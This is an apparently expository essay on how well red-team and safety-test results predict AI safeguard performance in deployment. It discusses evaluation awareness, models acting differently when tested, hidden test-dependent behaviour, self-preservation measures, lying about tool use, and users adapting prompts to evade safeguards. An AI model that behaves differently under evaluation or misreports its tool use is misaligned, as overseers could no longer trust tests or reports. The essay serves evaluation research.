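Degtiar and Rose note that an analyst can replace positivity with an assumption that outcomes change smoothly with the covariates. The estimate can then depend heavily on the assumed shape. In an invented example, a test with the safeguard on finds harmful output for 1% of prompts with a 10-page attachment and 2% of those with a 20-page attachment. Users also attach 60-page documents, which the test did not include. A model in which the rate rises by one percentage point every ten pages fits the test results exactly and gives a rate of 6% at 60 pages. A model in which the rate doubles every ten pages also fits them exactly, but gives 32%.

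A category such as language has no trend to extrapolate, so the information has to come from outside the test. Zivich and colleagues combine a statistical model of the trial with an outside model for the missing group. They removed the women from a trial's data and tried to recover the full trial's result. When they supplied accurate information about women, the estimate almost matched that result, though with a wider interval. When the information was inaccurate, the estimate overstated the benefit. The accurate information came from the women they had removed, so the exercise shows only that the method works when the outside information is right. They argue that using men's results for women also relies on an outside model, one in which gender makes no difference. A developer whose test included no Thai prompts could use results from similar safeguards tested in Thai as the outside information,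 with a wide margin for error.

Extrapolating to untried prompts is more reliable when the test missed them by chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test prompt elicits a harmful response, which can be far too small to show up in a single run. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a straight line between the logarithm of the number of prompts and −log(−log p). Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger sample of prompts.

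Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, they assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Their method can therefore forecast the risk from rare prompts that the test could have drawn but didn't, though not from prompts in a language that the test excluded.

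### Reporting bounds

A developer unwilling to assume anything about the untested prompts can report the best and worst cases. Suppose that 3% of deployment prompts are in an untested language and that the running example's figures hold for the other 97%. With the safeguard on, those 97% contribute 0.97 × 2.45% = 2.38 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The untested prompts add nothing if none produces harm and 3 points if all do, so the overall rate is between 2.38% and 5.38%.

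The same calculation gives ranges for the safeguard's effect:

| Quantity | Tested 97% | All deployment prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, safeguard off | 12.5% | 12.1% to 15.1% |
| Harm, safeguard on | 2.45% | 2.38% to 5.38% |
| Absolute reduction | 10.05 points | 6.75 to 12.75 points |
| Absolute reduction, if the safeguard never adds harm | 10.05 points | 9.75 to 12.75 points |
| Relative reduction, if the safeguard never adds harm | 80% | 64% to 84% |

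The assumption that a safeguard never adds harm is reasonable for a classifier that can only replace an answer with a refusal. It is less reasonable for extra training, which changes the model's answers in ways that are hard to predict. None of the ranges includes sampling error, and all of them still depend on exchangeability among the tested 97%.

Bounds can be enough to settle a question. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, studied a trial in which 74% of opioid patients on methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% of those on buprenorphine. They wanted to estimate the effect for 166,270 patients in ordinary care. The trial's rules would have excluded 2% of these patients because they were pregnant or under 18. Lu and Basu chose to count 90% as well represented in the trial, and the remaining 8% resembled few people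 in it.

Among the well-represented patients, methadone raised completion by 24.9 percentage points. Lu and Basu then supposed that its effect on everyone else was as bad as −4 times that, and the average effect across all patients still favoured methadone. Since −4 × 24.9 is almost −100 points, the worst possible effect, they had in practice calculated the lower bound on the average effect, which is about 12 points.

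*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes asking, in such cases, whether the planned action remains justified throughout the range. In the example, a developer willing to accept harm of up to 6% could deploy the safeguard without knowing more, but one with a limit of 4% should test the missing language before deploying.

The range between the bounds is as wide as the untested share, so the bounds are of little use for rare harms. If the harm rate among tested kinds of prompt is 0.01%, an untested share of 0.1% raises the upper bound to about 0.11%, eleven times the tested rate.

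### What zero harms can establish

A test that finds no harm is evidence about the distribution its prompts came from, and Kaur calculates how strong that evidence is. If the true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. For 520 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. Zero harms in 520 prompts therefore puts the harm rate at or below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but only for the tested distribution.

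Kaur calls it false certification when a system with a given harm rate produces a clean result:

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 prompts | Prompts that keep this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

The bound is weaker for deployment than for the test, even when all the conditions hold. Suppose the 520 clean prompts have the running example's mix of 104 plain and 416 disguised. The 104 plain prompts alone rule out only harm rates above 2.8%, and 95% of deployment requests are plain. The bound for deployment is then about 2.7%, nearly five times the bound for the test.

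Detecting a safeguard's effect takes more prompts than bounding a single harm rate. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, if the arms use separate prompts. The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur compares has 2,100 prompts.

Published results do not always include enough detail for these calculations. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones among all 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes fail, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience.

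### Red-teaming as a search for failures

Many red-teamers would object that they were never trying to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming has traditionally been used to learn qualitatively about a system's weaknesses, and only more recently to measure them. On this view, red-teamers are supposed to choose prompts because they succeed, and a representative sample would waste effort. In the running example's deployment, only 0.5% of harmful requests are evasive, so a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests would contain about five evasive ones.

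A discovered failure needs no transport condition. If a prompt produces instructions for a weapon on two separate runs, the tested system can produce them, whatever users usually ask. Kaur compares how well one failure and a clean result distinguish a harm rate of p from a rate of half p. For rare harms, the failure is much stronger evidence. With 520 prompts and p at 1%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. With p at 0.01%, a clean result shifts the odds by less than 3%, whereas a single harmful output nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

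A search can also probe the worst case, the highest success rate an attacker with given resources could reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an advantage of red teams that they can design inputs for the particular system under test. The best prompt found gives only a lower limit on the worst case, since a better attacker might find a more effective one. This makes the safeguard's effect on the worst case hard to measure. Suppose the best prompt found without the safeguard works 90% of the time, and the best found in a second search, with the safeguard, works 30% of the time. The safeguard may have blocked the best attacks, or the second search may have missed them.

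How reassuring a failed search is depends on the searchers. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A developer can estimate the first success rate by testing the red team on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but must then assume that the team would do equally well against the new system if it were unsafe. This assumption requires transporting the estimate between systems instead of between prompts. Kaur also warns that a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last, count as a single trial.

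The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that red teams may miss important classes of risk, and that what they find depends on who is on them and what they are told to do. Gaikwad distinguishes searching a fixed list of harms thoroughly, which automated attackers do better than people, from adding to the list, which usually takes someone who knows a setting unfamiliar to the developers. Automation also seems able to add to the list, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites work in which tests written by language models exposed unanticipated behaviours. But only two of that paper's 210 benchmarks look for entirely unforeseen risks.

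### Decisions that need a rate

One working jailbreak is enough to justify repairing a safeguard and to refute a claim that the safeguard blocks every request of some kind. If a single success could be catastrophic, one jailbreak is also enough to justify holding back a release. The developer can reach these conclusions without knowing how often users send such prompts.

A developer needs a rate to decide whether a safeguard prevents enough harm to justify refusing some harmless requests, or which of two safeguards to deploy. Discovering that evasive requests exist does not provide that rate. In the running example, the safeguard could prevent 90% of the harm in deployment or only 68%, depending on how many of users' disguised requests are evasive.

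Approving a release is harder than blocking one because approval relies on not having found failures. The developer needs either enough clean prompts from the right distribution or a search with a known success rate against unsafe systems. For the rarest harms, clean prompts cannot be enough. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that it is the true one. For such harms, Kaur advises stating that clean results cannot certify the system and naming the other evidence on which the release depends.

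## Do the safeguard, the model and the users behave in deployment as they did in the test?

Reweighting assumes that a prompt of a given kind gets the same result in deployment as it got in the test. This assumption includes consistency, which can fail if the developer changes the product, the model recognises a test, or users share what gets past the safeguard.

### Versions of the safeguard

The safeguard may change after the test. Suppose a classifier blocks too many harmless requests, so the product team raises the score at which it blocks. Plain harmful requests now succeed 3% of the time instead of 1%. In the running example's deployment, where 5% of harmful requests are disguised and the safeguard misses a tenth of those, harm rises from 1.25% to 3.15%. The safeguard then prevents 75% of the harm instead of 90%.

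If the classifier reads only the user's input, the developer can work out the harm rate at any threshold without a new test. Such a classifier either blocks a prompt or leaves the model's reply unchanged, so the developer can calculate the rate from the stored scores and the results with the safeguard off. A new model or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) requires a new test because it changes the replies.

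Tools can matter even more than thresholds. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. When the models could only converse, they refused 73% to almost 100% of the requests. When they had suitable tools and an instruction to act, refusals fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%. Refusals also fell, by 6 to 55 points, when the models had the tools but were told to reply in conversation. A judge model scored the conversations, while the researchers counted tool calls in the tool settings, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. Even so, a developer who tests refusal training in a chat window learns little about whether the same model will refuse when working as an agent.

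The developer could instead treat the tool set as a covariate. Reweighting can then adjust for the difference in tools if some test prompts ran with tools and X records which ones did. If no test prompts ran with tools, adding the tool set to X replaces the consistency failure with a positivity failure, because the test has no prompts with tools to reweight.

How a request reaches the model can also affect the response. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared models' protective responses, such as advice to seek urgent care, across three channels, including text and voice. Every model's behavior varied by channel, but not in the same direction, so no single correction would adjust text results to predict voice results. The study had only thirty responses per condition, all in one language.

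Changing the judge between the test and deployment can make it look as if the safeguard has changed. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, checked 200 of their automated judge's labels against a person's. The two agreed on 80%, and the published figures imply that the judge flagged about 16% of the responses that the person considered harmless. Suppose a developer had people score the test and then used a judge like this one to monitor deployment. If the true harm rate in deployment were 1.25%, as predicted, the judge would still flag about 17% of responses as harmful.

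### Models that recognise a test

People may behave differently when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The equivalent in language models is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is in a test. A model can recognise a test only from its input, and test prompts often contain hints, such as an implausible scenario, that a coarse X does not record.

Much of the research shows only that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that the internal distinction grew stronger with model size across 15 models. Neither result shows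 that a model behaves differently in the two settings, since it could represent the difference internally and still give the same answer.

An experimenter has to vary the signs of a test and keep the request the same to show that those signs change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 harmful and 200 benign requests, each in English and five Indian languages. Every request was paired with each of five short introductions, including a neutral one that mentioned neither monitoring nor testing. Four open models gave 47,880 responses in total. The judge that labelled refusals could not see which introduction the model had received. The table gives the rise in refusals compared with the neutral introduction, in percentage points.

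| What the introduction told the model | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a safety test (as a configuration tag) | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a scored safety test (in plain words) | +13.8 | +3.9 |

With the plain statement, refusals of harmful requests rose for every model in every language, by an average of 10.6 points in English. Mentioning a safety team added 4.6 points to the effect of logging alone, although that introduction never used the word "test".

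This is strong evidence that information about a test changes behaviour, but it probably overstates the effect in an ordinary red-team test, where the model isn't told it is being tested. If a model recognised a fifth of the prompts as tests by itself and reacted to each as strongly as these models did to the plain statement in English, its refusal rate would rise by about 2 percentage points. Garg and colleagues also tested only mid-sized models with their reasoning switched off. They cite Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a similar gap in compliance above 1% in only five of 25 models.

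Reasoning models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model voiced this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the suspicion from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted it. But those tests measured the model's own deception, not its answers to users' harmful requests.

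Other researchers suppress test recognition inside the model, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. Fixing these neurons at their ordinary level almost eliminated such mentions and reduced refusals. But refusals fell even in responses that did not mention a test, and the mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back while mentions of testing stayed rare. Suppressing test recognition can therefore weaken refusal directly, so a fall in refusals does not prove that the model had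 been refusing because it recognised a test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar warning. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an intervention meant to suppress test recognition lowered a measure of self-preservation from 33% to 22%, and one meant to strengthen recognition lowered it to 27%. If test recognition had been hiding the behaviour, suppressing that recognition should have raised the score.

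Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious, either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models can comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. A developer therefore can't assume that test recognition makes a safeguard look better than it is.

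A model may behave differently in tests than in deployment even if its written reasoning never mentions a test, so checking the reasoning for such mentions is not enough to rule this out. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to follow a coding habit more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the first model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, and the model still followed the habit 7 points more often in tests. The gap in the second model was 65 points.

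### Does recognition change the safeguard's effect?

Most of these experiments compare tests with ordinary use for one version of a model, whereas a safeguard's effect is the difference in harm between an arm with the safeguard and an arm without it. If recognising a test changes harm by the same number of percentage points in both arms, the effect in points stays the same, as an earlier example showed. Ung and colleagues also consider the case where the relative effect is the same inside and outside a study. For example, suppose a separate classifier stops 90% of harmful replies whether or not the model recognises a test. Because the model is more cautious in the test, the harm rate without the classifier is 10% there and 13% in deployment. The classifier then lowers the rate by 9 points in the test and 11.7 in deployment.

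To calculate the 11.7, the developer needs the harm rate in deployment without the safeguard. If the product ran without the safeguard before launch, a judge could score a sample of replies from that period.

Refusal training carries a greater risk, because the trained behaviour may depend on signs that the model is being tested. In the worst case, training cuts the rate of harm from 10% to 1% in the test but leaves it at 10% in deployment, so none of the measured 9-point reduction carries over to users.

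Ung and colleagues point to factorial trials, which randomise two treatments at once, as a source of evidence about such interactions. One such trial, HOPE-3, assigned more than 12,000 people to a statin or a placebo and, separately, to blood-pressure drugs or a placebo. It found no strong evidence that the statin's relative effect depended on the blood-pressure drugs. A developer could similarly run every prompt with the safeguard on and off, each time with and without Garg and colleagues' notice that it is a test. This would show whether the safeguard's effect depends on announcing the test, but not how often the model recognises an unannounced test.

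### Users who adapt

Users may behave differently in deployment even if the safeguard and the model behave as they did in the test. After a refusal, some people leave, while others retry or rephrase. Some of those who find a wording that works share it. Attackers who deliberately search for such wordings will find more of them over time. Each prompt may still have the same chance of producing harm as in the test, but the mix of prompts depends on the safeguard.

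In the running example, 5% of harmful requests were disguised before launch, and 10% of those were evasive requests, which the safeguard misses. Suppose that after launch, 10% of harmful requests are disguised and 80% of those are evasive. Plain requests still produce harm 1% of the time and evasive ones 60% of the time, so the overall harm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.8 × 60% = 5.7%. The table separates the effects of the two changes.

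| Disguised share | Evasive share of disguised | Harm, safeguard on | Reduction from the old 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | one tenth | 1.25% | 11.25 points |
| 10% | one tenth | 1.5% | 11 points |
| 5% | four fifths | 3.35% | 9.15 points |
| 10% | four fifths | 5.7% | 6.8 points |

The safeguard still prevents more than half of the harm, but less than the predicted 90%. If disguised requests rose to about a quarter of the total, with four fifths of them evasive, harm per request would be back at 12.5% and the safeguard would have no net benefit.

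Weighting the test to match pre-launch traffic cannot correct this error. The weights reproduce the mix of requests users sent when nothing blocked them, and a larger sample of the old logs only measures that mix more precisely. The developer needs the mix users will send in response to the safeguard, which no log contains yet.

Computer scientists study this problem under the name of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020 for models that change the data they meet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. They split a model's error after deployment into its error on current data and the change that deployment causes. If H(on, D) is the harm rate with the safeguard on for a mix of prompts D, their equation becomes

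H(on, D_new) = H(on, D_old) + [H(on, D_new) − H(on, D_old)],

or 5.7% = 1.25% + 4.45 points. Reweighting to old traffic estimates only the 1.25%. The second term can also be negative, for instance if attackers give up and leave.

Logs from after the launch show the right traffic for only the safeguarded arm. Weighting that arm to them gives the correct 5.7%, as long as X distinguishes evasive requests. Weighting the other arm to the same logs gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, which makes the effect 9.3 points. But that 15% assumes that people would disguise their requests to evade a safeguard even if there were none. To find what launching the safeguard achieved, the developer should weight the safeguarded arm to traffic from after the launch and the other arm to traffic from before it, which gives 12.5 − 5.7 = 6.8 points. This still assumes that nothing else changed the traffic in the meantime.

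The number of requests can change as well as their mix. Suppose that 1,250 of 10,000 harmful requests produced harm before launch. At a harm rate of 5.7%, there would be 456 harms if some attackers left and only 8,000 requests remained, and 684 if retries raised the total to 12,000.

Giving the safeguard to only some users does not necessarily remove the problem. In the job-training trial that Dahabreh and colleagues use to explain interference, people in the untrained group might get the course materials from friends in the trained group. Similarly, users with the safeguard might learn how to disguise harmful requests and share the method with users without the safeguard. Disguised requests succeed more often than undisguised ones even without the safeguard, so harm would rise in the comparison group and the safeguard would look more effective than it is.

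Developers usually respond to adaptation by retraining the safeguard on whatever gets through, and users then adapt again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Determined attackers may well react too strongly for retraining to settle. Even when it settles, the resulting safeguard is only the best one for the traffic it produces. A different safeguard might lead to different traffic and less harm.

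### Users who try again

Retries also change what the developer should count. For a user who may retry, the outcome is whether any attempt produces harmful output.

Take users with disguised requests and the original mix, in which a tenth of disguises are evasive. On a single attempt, harm falls from 60% without the safeguard to 6% with it, a reduction of 90%. Now give each user up to five attempts. Without the safeguard, 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, eventually succeed. The result with the safeguard depends on how they retry:

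- If they resend the same wording, only the tenth with an evasive disguise can succeed, and 99% of those do. The overall rate is 9.9%, so the reduction is still 90%.
- If they choose a new disguise at random each time, the rate is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6%, and the reduction is 73%.

Users who learn from each refusal would do better than random choice, so for them the reduction would be smaller still.

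Compounding an average failure rate over repeated attempts can greatly overestimate how many prompts will produce an unsafe response. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 7.5% of the responses were unsafe whether they ran each prompt five times or 150 times. If every prompt had failed at that rate, about 1,840 would have produced at least one unsafe response within five runs, and nearly all would have within 150. The actual numbers were 771 and 1,554, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

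Even with a separate failure rate for each prompt, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption but warns that conditions on the company's servers could make repeated responses similar. Independence is even less plausible when users rephrase, because each new attempt draws on the last refusal. Running every test prompt many times therefore gives a fair estimate for users who resend the same words, but not for those who change them.

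## How well have such predictions done when they were checked?

Checking a transported effect requires measuring it in the target population too. Economists and education researchers have done this for social programmes. Their checks are relevant to red-teaming because the evaluators usually chose their test sites instead of sampling them.

### Predictions from chosen sites

The largest check concerns Opower, a company that sends letters to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. Each letter compares the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million American households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) used household data from the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

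Conditions were unusually favourable for a good prediction. The ten sites contained 508,000 households across the country, and Allcott had data on 12 covariates expected on theoretical grounds to modify the effect, such as electric heating and the age of the house. Nearly all the later sites resembled the first ten in house size and in electricity use relative to neighbours. The letters were nearly the same everywhere and households generally did not know they were in a trial, so consistency was also plausible, and the main risk was a failure of exchangeability.

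The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but by only 1.26% at the later ones. For the later sites, outcome modelling predicted a cut of 1.92%, which was too high by about a half, and reweighting predicted 1.67%, which was too high by about a third. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

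Outcome modelling did worse than no adjustment. In the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes. Such homes were more common at the later sites (36% against 12%), so the model predicted a larger effect there, but the true effect was smaller. Predicted and actual savings at individual sites were uncorrelated. Allcott had only average covariates for the later sites, which limited the adjustment. But when he used full data to predict each of the first ten sites from the other nine, a more flexible model or a closer match between sites reduced the typical error by only about 5%.

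Allcott traced the decline to how sites entered the programme. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other customers later. On average, each further site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more strongly. For-profit utilities, whose customers responded less, tended to wait for results from elsewhere. The recorded characteristics of utilities explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

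The targeting of heavy users was the only deliberate selection of responsive households. According to Allcott, neither Opower nor the utilities initially knew much about how the effect would vary between utilities. Red-teamers know far more about which prompts a safeguard stops, so their selection is likely to be stronger.

Repeating the trial in ten places did not reveal the problem either. Each of the first 11 sites had an effect of at least 1.34%, but 67 of the next 100 had an effect below that. Agreement between red teams could mislead a developer in the same way.

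Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) studied Reading First, an American programme for teaching young children to read. They estimated what an evaluation of Reading First would have found if it had covered only the school districts chosen by 11 other education studies. On average, the measured effect would have been 0.10 standard deviations lower than the effect in the wider population, which they consider a substantial bias. The benchmark came from every district in 15 states, according to an earlier account of the project, *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012).

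The 11 studies did not choose their districts with Reading First in mind, so nobody deliberately picked places where the program would do badly. A developer therefore cannot assume that taking prompts from an unrelated project makes a test unbiased, or guess the direction of the bias from the testers' intentions.

### How much reweighting explains

Other researchers have measured how much of the difference between sites disappears when participants have the same covariates. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) reweighted the sites in a series of welfare-to-work trials to give them the same mix of participants. Differences between participants explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) compares behavioural experiments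 with their replications and finds little evidence that recorded differences between participants explain the failures to replicate, though some experiments were too noisy to tell.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) is the broadest test. It reports the welfare-to-work figure and adds an analysis of two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers treated one as the study and the other as the target, and hid the target's outcomes. They predicted the target's result from its participants' covariates, such as age, gender, education, income and political views, and compared the prediction with the hidden result.

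The 95% prediction intervals contained the target's hidden result less often than the roughly 95% of the time expected if the conditions for transport had held. This was true both with a doubly robust estimator and with weights that balance the covariates. Sometimes the adjusted intervals contained the result less often than unadjusted ones, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after adjusting. The adjusted estimates were also not reliably closer to the target's result.

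Jin and colleagues discuss a more favourable finding by Kern and colleagues, who reported in 2016 that covariate adjustment gave predictions that were right on average across sites in another set of multi-site trials. The two findings are compatible, because errors at individual sites can cancel in an average. Accuracy on average is little help to a developer with one product, who needs the prediction to be right for that product's users.

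The covariates in the psychology experiments were also mostly demographic, and age or income may have little to do with how people answer a question about moral judgment. A developer can record features closer to the safeguard's mechanism, such as an input classifier's score. Reweighting might therefore work better for safeguards, but no comparable set of checks exists to show whether it does.

Jin and colleagues found a way to use covariates even when adjusting for them is not enough. They measured how far the covariates differed between two sites, and how far the outcomes differed in ways the covariates did not explain, both in standard deviations. The unexplained difference was usually no larger than the difference in covariates. They therefore built intervals of the form

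transported estimate ± (covariate difference × standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome),

and these contained the target's result about 95% of the time in most cases.

They warn that the pattern should hold only where sites differ in many small, accidental ways, and give a change in recruitment, from students to middle-aged people, as a counterexample. Moving from red-teamers to real users is also a change in recruitment. The intervals would also be too wide to be useful in the running example, where disguised requests make up 80% of the test and 5% of the target, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. With the safeguard on, the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome is 0.41, so the interval around the predicted harm rate of 2.45% would extend 77 percentage points in each direction.

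### Forecasts from replayed conversations

AI developers can check a forecast more easily than economists can, because they see what their models do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked forecasts for ChatGPT. They took a random sample of users' messages to an earlier model and had the new model reply to each one, given the conversation up to that point. A grader model scored the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader scored the new model's replies to its own users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

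This design makes exchangeability and positivity much easier to defend, because the test prompts are users' own messages with the conversation that led up to them. However, users may ask the new model different things, and the replay may not reproduce the live product's conditions. The sample also leaves out some traffic, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest.

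Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Both use real users' prompts, but OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because they had caused misbehaviour. The simplest forecast was whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. There were 27 cases, covering nine categories across three changes of model.

| Change in the production rate | Cases | Replays correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
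|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The replays' advantage comes entirely from the larger changes. Both methods did little better than guessing on the smaller changes, where poor predictions matter less.

The score of 12 to 7 also rests on very few kinds of content. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, and violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, accounts for the remaining two-case difference. Ties are still a weakness in a test. The production rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while both models scored 0% unsafe on the Challenging Prompts.

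For violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share on these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The replays correctly predicted a fall. The study does not explain why the results on Challenging Prompts and in production moved in opposite directions, but a difference in the mix of prompts would be enough to cause this.

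In the running example without the safeguard, suppose a new model version produces harm on 5% of plain requests instead of 10%, but on 70% of disguised requests instead of 60%. Harm rises from 50% to 57% in the test, where most requests are disguised, but falls from 12.5% to 8.25% in deployment, where most are plain. A developer who recorded which requests were disguised could correct for this by reweighting the test results to match the mix of requests in deployment.

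Williams and colleagues used unadjusted scores on the Challenging Prompts to forecast direction. To forecast rates for GPT-5.4, they fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' scores to those models' production rates. They did not reweight the prompts by their covariates, so the study is good evidence against predicting deployment behaviour directly from prompts that had caused failures, but it does not test whether the transport formula could make such prompts useful for prediction.

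### The size of the errors

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Some of this correlation arises because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change between models would also predict that extremism is rare and invented facts are common.

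Williams and colleagues therefore made that assumption their main comparison. Their first registered hypothesis was that the replays would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's production rates did. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. The replays were most useful for the rates that changed more, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will do so.

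The test's scoring rule gives common kinds of misbehaviour more influence, so three categories largely decided the result:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. In the first row, by contrast, the replays predicted a threefold rise that extrapolating from the previous model's rate would not have suggested.

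The second hypothesis was that the replays would predict production rates more accurately than estimates from Challenging Prompts did. The replays were more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised their own forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the production results. Using the forecasts registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

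To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because these users' messages came from the right population, any gap between the replay and production had to be due to the replay's technical environment. The researchers compared these replays with replays on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the error from the change in users' messages. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

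In causal terms, the environment error is a failure of consistency, and the prompt-mix error comes from a change in the target population. Sampling prompts from real traffic had reduced the prompt-mix error so much that the environment error became the larger one. Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment error came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that served users, which they have since fixed. The two errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both parts of it are wrong.

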